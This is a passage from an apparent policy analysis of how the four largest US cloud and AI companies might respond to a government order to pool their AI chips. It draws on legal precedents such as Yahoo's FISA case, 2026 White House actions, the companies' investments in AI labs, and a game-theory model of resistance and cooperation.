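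The companies have buildings and grid connections ready for new chips. Officials could have Nvidia deliver the project's chips to a site Microsoft had prepared for its own, but then they would need Microsoft's help again. Microsoft could charge a high price for the space or insist on running the machines itself.

Money would be another obstacle. At $30,000 each, 11 million H100-equivalents would cost $330 billion. Even at half that price, the total would be more than five times what the Pentagon has requested for all its purchases under the act in the 2027 financial year.

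A much smaller project could avoid most of these problems. The secure one-gigawatt site that Harris and Harris recommend would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio. That is less than 1 per cent of the chips the world would produce in 2027 if the stock tripled again. The delay to the four companies' own orders would be too small to be worth a lawsuit. But the project would have only half as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

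### Yahoo's secret case

Yahoo's dispute over surveillance gives a good idea of what happens when a large internet company defies a federal order. In 2007 Congress let the government require internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo received such a demand late that year and refused, arguing that the demand violated its users' constitutional rights. In April 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ordered Yahoo to comply.

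After Yahoo decided to appeal, the government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day and Yahoo began to comply, according to The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*. The company began handing over data in May, before the appeal court had ruled, and lost the appeal in August. The public learned of the threatened fine only in 2014, when the court allowed the release of documents from the case. Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, said then that the company "had to fight every step of the way", according to PBS.

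Yahoo, with about $7 billion in annual revenue, could have tolerated a fine of $250,000 a day. But the government wanted the fine to double every week, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*. The first week would have cost Yahoo $1.75 million, and the total after n weeks would have been $1.75 million × (2^n − 1). After twelve weeks, Yahoo would have owed $7.2 billion, more than its entire 2007 revenue. For a company with 64 times as much revenue, the total would have passed a year's revenue only six weeks later, so even Alphabet couldn't wait out a fine like this during a year-long appeal.

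With the court's permission, the government also showed other companies documents from Yahoo's case to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 list when companies joined the programme, known as PRISM: Microsoft in September 2007 (before Yahoo's defeat), Google in January 2009 and Facebook in June 2009. The companies denied that they had given the government direct access to their servers. Some may have objected in ways that are still secret, but none is known to have fought as hard as Yahoo.

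Handing over copies of messages did these companies very little harm, and because it was done in secret, few users could complain. Losing half its chips would immediately hurt a company and its customers. Yahoo's case is therefore better evidence of how a company behaves after losing in court than of how hard it would fight to keep its chips.

The penalties for defying a pooling order would start lower, with a fine of at most $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both for anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act. The fine is trivial for Amazon, but an executive would worry about prison. The government can also ask a judge to order the company to obey. If the company still refused, the judge could hold it in contempt and impose daily fines like those the government sought against Yahoo, though few boards would let a dispute go that far.

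### The June order and the September accord

The administration has mostly asked AI companies for agreements in 2026. Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The section of the order on this framework cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models, according to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

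Even this was a big change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft of the order. Ten days after he signed the final version, his Commerce Department imposed the controls on Anthropic, which had already given the government a preview of its model. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners they had vetted (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI hadn't received an order, but it had just seen Anthropic switch off its best models.

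On 29 September Trump agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI, with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Together they owned more compute than Alphabet at the end of 2025, so an accord on chips with the same signatories would have left out a large part of the four companies' compute.

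*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the signatories' four main commitments: to build internal controls that track dangerous abilities and can block cyberattacks, put a dedicated team in charge of those controls, hire an outside auditor, and form an independent board committee to oversee the work. Several companies were already doing some of this. The accord doesn't require anyone to share compute.

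Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is legally voluntary and sets out no clear consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, 2026, *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*), though it mentions possible future laws or regulations. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that mislead consumers, so it might pursue a company that broke its public promises.

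The accord has become more specific since then. In early December the six companies agreed to have the safety team and auditor in place by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. But Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have accepted light obligations and can decide how to meet them, so their agreement doesn't show that Google or Meta would give up half of its chips if Trump merely asked.

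### What would make a company accept pooling

Payment at market rates would remove much of the reason to resist, especially for companies that mainly rent out their chips. A long contract might even pay more than the market. If a chip's hourly rental price fell by a quarter each year, a four-year contract at the starting price would earn 46 per cent more than renting it out year by year. Banks might also lend more cheaply against a federal contract, which matters now that most of the four companies spend more cash than they bring in. But rental prices rose in early 2026, and a company that expected them to keep rising would want a contract price that rose too.

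Rent wouldn't fully compensate Alphabet or Meta if their own labs had to stop training, because they might expect their next model to be worth far more than the rent. The government could also offer companies access to whatever the project built. For Amazon and Microsoft, whose own labs are behind, a licence to sell the best model in the world could be worth more than the compute they gave up. Alphabet would gain less, because its competitors would presumably get the same model. Officials might also classify the model once they saw what it could do, and then none of the companies could sell it.

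The government could offer a company a contract to run the pool. This would let the company keep its staff together and its software private, and give it a reason not to delay repairs. Contractors already operate most American nuclear weapons laboratories, including Sandia, which a Honeywell subsidiary runs. The contract would also build on companies' voluntary compute partnerships with national laboratories. It would suit Google best, since few others know how to run TPUs at scale.

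Companies would also want more legal protection than section 707 of the Defense Production Act gives them. Another law lets defence agencies promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, but losses from breaking a cloud customer's contract hardly fit that description. Congress could go further and grant immunity, as it did in 2008 for telephone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. That immunity ended dozens of lawsuits, but the companies had to wait years for it, so a careful lawyer would want it in place before the company handed over any chips.

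These offers work only if the companies believe them. The government can normally cancel a contract whenever it likes, paying for work done and the costs of stopping but not for lost profits. The Pentagon cancelled Microsoft's JEDI contract when its needs changed. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, and a new president may not want the project. Microsoft could reasonably ask for a large payment in advance, or for a fixed sum if the government cancelled early. If officials refused both, Microsoft would have to assume the offer was worth less than it looked.

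### When companies refuse, bargain or comply

Companies have openly refused government demands that they thought were unlawful or would break a promise to customers, when they could go to court before the penalties became severe. Yahoo did so in 2007 and Anthropic in 2026. Apple publicly refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI dropped that case after paying someone else to open the phone. A company is most likely to avoid punishment for refusing if the government can get what it needs elsewhere. Amazon would be in that position if Nvidia could supply the same amount of compute within a few months.

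It also matters whether the government has made a formal demand. The telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records after September 2001 because the agency had no court order. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts. He said this while defending himself against insider trading charges, on which a jury convicted him, so it is weak evidence of retaliation. But the refusal shows that a company may turn down a request even if it would have obeyed a formal order to do the same thing.

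Bargaining is more likely when officials can damage a company's main business within hours and are willing to negotiate the terms. Anthropic's response to the June export controls and Intel's decision to give the government shares both fit this pattern. The companies also have reasons to bargain when nobody is threatening them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that large technology firms were pitching ideas in August 2026 to keep getting federal contracts. Negotiating in private helps both sides, because executives can make concessions and officials can drop demands without looking weak.

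Companies comply without much resistance when a demand places little burden on them, as with the September accord, or once a court has ruled and refused to suspend the order, as Yahoo did in May 2008. A company can also change its response, and Yahoo went from refusing to complying in about six months. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when it negotiated with the Commerce Department, so an ongoing lawsuit doesn't prevent a private deal.

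A company would probably haggle over a priority order for 50,000 H100-equivalents at the normal price, then comply. If the order were for half of its chips, the company would more likely sue while negotiating privately, using the threat of an injunction to get better terms. Alphabet and Meta would have the strongest reason to refuse a forced merger outright.

Officials would probably start with a private request to avoid a public fight, but the companies' lawyers would want the protection of a formal order. The two sides could first agree on the price and the amount of compute, then write those terms into an order. To the public, it would look as though the government had forced the companies to comply.

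## Whether the four companies would act together

A company that negotiates privately with the government has to guess what the other three are doing. If Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all refuse to pool their chips, Alphabet risks little by refusing too. If one of them has already agreed, Alphabet may lose a contract to a competitor by refusing. All four would want fair payment and control of their own data centres, but their other interests differ considerably.

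### What each company has at stake

Three of the four companies own shares in the independent labs that rent their chips. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company and Google held 13.4 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offer price, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. None of these shares carries a vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company, so Amazon and Google couldn't make it join a pool or stay out of one.

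Microsoft owns a larger share of OpenAI, about 27 per cent on 31 March 2026, counting securities that can turn into shares, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). That figure may not reflect the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed at about the same time, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler estimated would cut Microsoft's share to about 23 per cent. At the round's valuation of $852 billion, a stake of 23 to 27 per cent would be worth $196 billion to $230 billion. OpenAI is also a customer, and brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

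Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, though $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Microsoft has a small stake in Anthropic.

Because of these holdings, the four companies would care a lot about which lab led the project. Suppose the government chose OpenAI, and this added $100 billion to OpenAI's value and took $100 billion off Anthropic's. Microsoft would gain $23–27 billion, minus a small loss on its Anthropic shares. Alphabet would lose $13.4 billion. Amazon would lose $14.6 billion on Anthropic and gain less than $2 billion on OpenAI if it had made only the unconditional part of its OpenAI investment.

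An order could also affect the rent that AI labs pay for compute. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, which averages about $16.5 billion and $11 billion a year. It owes the money "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus quoted by Lichtenberg, but Amazon could hardly bill Anthropic for chips it had handed to the government. If the government paid the same rent, Amazon would lose no rental income, but its stake in Anthropic could still lose billions in value.

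Amazon would find it hard to supply many of its own chips without hurting Anthropic. If Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 58 per cent of the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Company | What it could gain from a pool | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Rent; a contract to run its TPUs | Google DeepMind's independence; part of its Anthropic stake |
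| Microsoft | Rent; a leading role for OpenAI | OpenAI's custom, if another lab led the project |
| Amazon | Rent; a better model to sell than its own | Anthropic's custom and part of its stake |
| Meta | Access to a better model than its own | Advertising revenue and its own lab |

Alphabet needs a pool least, because it already has a leading lab and the most compute. Meta would have the most trouble turning pooling into a business, because it has never depended on renting out chips. But if Meta's lab had fallen well behind, access to the project's model might be worth more to it than any model it could train alone.

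### Who would run the pool

Most of the chips would stay where they are, so somebody would have to assign work across many sites, keep the software compatible and answer to officials when something broke. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet all do this for outside customers. To argue for the role, Amazon and Microsoft could point to their classified data centres, and Alphabet to its experience with TPUs. Meta could keep its own sites running but would be an unlikely choice to manage everyone else's, so it would mostly contribute chips.

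The contract to run the pool could be worth much more than the fee, because the company that won it would see which jobs the other labs ran, how efficiently they ran them and what they were short of. Ordinary cloud contracts already raise this concern. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may learn things that help them compete with it, and may put their own needs first when compute is scarce. A company would worry more if a federal order forced it to let a rival see its work.

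The three cloud companies, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, would have reason to compete for the contract to run the pool, as Amazon and Microsoft did for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. The government could split the work among them, which would reduce resentment but leave each with a smaller contract. If it hired Oracle instead, all four companies would only be contributing compute, and they would find it much easier to agree to oppose the order.

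### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American customers' orders for scarce advanced chips before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". MacKenzie describes this requirement in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, an article from an advocacy group that supported the bill.

Microsoft publicly backed a bill to curb Nvidia's chip exports to China. Officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, while Meta and Google took no position, according to a press report that Reuters relayed but could not immediately verify. Anthropic also supported the bill. It would have given Amazon and Microsoft priority over Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025), it would also have exempted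 trusted companies from some export licences, which would have helped them supply their data centres abroad.

Nvidia opposed the bill because it would have restricted its sales to China. The company warned that the bill would distort the market, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*, and denied that American customers were short of chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed the bill, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* also objects that the bill covered even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules.

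The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but the House version didn't include it, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Congress left it out of the final text. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes this as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. Members of both chambers had also introduced the act as a separate bill, which will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

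Only Microsoft openly supported this bill, although the four companies had little reason to disagree over it, since none would have lost chips to another. Google depends less on Nvidia because it has TPUs. Meta's silence is harder to explain because it buys Nvidia chips in huge numbers. It may not have wanted to quarrel with its main supplier or with the White House.

Microsoft and Amazon supported a rule that put them near the front of the queue for chips, so they evidently don't object in principle to the government deciding who gets chips first. But a priority order for a national project would put the government ahead of them. Nvidia might be slow to help them fight that order, since they had just opposed Nvidia in Congress.

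### Who supported Anthropic in court

When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, the companies had a chance to defend one of their suppliers or customers. Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute* reports that Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft all filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The court papers include a brief from Microsoft, but the other industry briefs came from associations, and neither Google nor Amazon signed them.

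Microsoft (2026) filed a brief in its own name in San Francisco on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued. It wrote as a major military contractor that builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the Pentagon. It pointed out that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products but had given its contractors no time. It asked the judge to pause the designation for existing contracts, and said the most important reason was to let the two sides negotiate. It also agreed with Anthropic that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

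The confusion probably came from FIRE's *[Proposed] Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). Its signatories include the free-speech organisation FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute, the First Amendment Lawyers Association and Chamber of Progress. Chamber of Progress is a technology policy group that gets money from Google and Amazon, as Digital Watch itself notes, but funding a signatory is not the same as filing a brief.

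Four trade associations also supported Anthropic: TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association. They filed in San Francisco in March, in Washington in April, and in San Francisco again in June with TechNet's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026). TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Washington, names no individual company as a signatory. Google and Amazon both belong to CCIA, so they had some part in this, but membership doesn't show that either company approved the text.

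In their April brief, the associations asked the court to set the designation aside and agreed with Anthropic that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. Microsoft had asked only for a pause and had not made the free-speech argument. The associations and Microsoft used the same law firm, Crowell & Moring, and some of the same lawyers. A company that wants to oppose the government without attracting attention can evidently let an association make the harsher arguments. Groups representing Google and Apple had also appealed directly to Trump before Anthropic sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026).

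Some Google employees went further than the company did. More than 30 staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed their own brief backing Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Backs Anthropic in Pentagon Fallout Despite Heated Rivalry* puts the number at 37. The employees signed in a personal capacity, so their brief isn't evidence of their employers' views.

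Amazon and Google had invested heavily in Anthropic and sold its models to their own cloud customers, but they left the public argument to others. They might fight harder for their own chips than they did for Anthropic's contracts. But they would also have more to fear from an angry president if they defied him themselves.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, apparently accepting terms that Anthropic had refused. Something similar had already happened among the four companies. In 2018 Google's staff objected to its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the military. According to Nolan, Google declined to renew its contract, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. If Google refused to run a pool, officials would have good reason to expect an offer from Amazon or Microsoft.

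### A two-company illustration

Suppose two companies receive the same pooling order, and each must choose to cooperate or resist without knowing the other's choice. If both resist, the order fails and each gets 9 points, where points measure everything the company values. If both cooperate, they share the work and each gets 7. If only one cooperates, it gets 11 for running the pool, and the other gets 4 because it loses chips, contracts and customers.

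| | If the other company resists | If the other company cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting brings | 9 | 4 |
| Cooperating brings | 11 | 7 |

Each company does better by cooperating with the order, whatever it expects the other to do. If the other resists, it gets 11 by cooperating and 9 by resisting. If the other cooperates, it gets 7 by cooperating and 4 by resisting. Both therefore cooperate and get 7, although each would have got 9 if both had resisted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to resist together wouldn't help unless it was enforceable, because each company would gain by breaking it.

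In this example, the government only has to make a convincing offer of the contract to whichever company cooperates alone. Both companies then cooperate, so the government never has to pay the 11.

The value of cooperating while the other company resists might fall from 11 to 8, perhaps because officials split the contract or because the companies doubt that Congress will fund it. A company that expects the other to resist would then do better by resisting too, since it would get 9 instead of 8. Joint resistance becomes stable, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its decision alone. Joint cooperation also remains stable, because a company that resisted alone would get 4 instead of 7.

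The outcome then depends on how much the companies trust each other. If a company thinks the other will resist with probability p, resisting brings it 9p + 4(1 − p) on average and cooperating brings 8p + 7(1 − p), so resisting is better only when p is above 75 per cent. That level of confidence is harder to reach with four companies. If one defection would break the resistance, and each of the other three were independently 90 per cent likely to hold out, the chance that all three did would be 73 per cent. A company would then do slightly better by cooperating, even though it thought each rival very likely to resist.

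A good chance of winning in court would make resisting alone less dangerous. If the value of resisting alone rose from 4 to 8, and running the pool was also worth 8, each company would do better to resist, whatever the other did, so the companies would hardly need to trust each other.

### What the model leaves out

The model has two companies decide once, but real companies deal with each other for years. Suppose the two expect to face the same choice repeatedly, with the original reward of 11, and each would stop resisting for good if the other ever broke ranks. A company that breaks ranks gains 2 in that round, then loses 2 in every later one. Joint resistance can therefore last if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Amazon and Microsoft meet constantly over federal contracts and legislation, so that condition might hold for ordinary disputes. It might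 fail for a pooling order, because a company that expected the project to produce superintelligence might not care much about the next dispute.

Antitrust law limits what the companies could agree to do. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city government raised their fees. If Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet agreed to withhold compute until the government paid more, they would run much the same risk. They could still lobby together or support each other's lawsuits, because the Court has long protected joint efforts to influence the government. Cooperating under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved would also be safer than a joint refusal, because the Defense Production Act gives companies that do so a defence against antitrust claims.

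Each company can lawfully learn what the others think of an order through trade associations. If all four were willing to let a shared association sue, each would have some evidence that the others were serious about resisting. But an association can't stop a member from making a private deal, and it may say little if its members disagree.

The model also gives both companies the same payoffs, but the four companies' payoffs would probably differ. Meta probably couldn't win the contract to run the pool, so officials would have less to offer it. Alphabet might value Google DeepMind's independence more than any hosting fee. Amazon and Microsoft look easier to win over, provided the government didn't insist on a lead lab that would ruin their investments. If those two agreed first, they would bring almost 6 million H100-equivalents to the pool at end-2025 levels, and the government might decide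 it didn't need the others.

Timing could also change the result. In the version where running the pool is worth 8, a company that sued publicly on the first day would show its rival that it meant to resist, and the rival would then do best by resisting too. In the version where it is worth 11, the rival would learn from the same lawsuit that the contract was available. Officials could keep the companies from learning each other's plans by classifying the talks, or they could approach one company first with an offer that expired before it could find out what the others would do.
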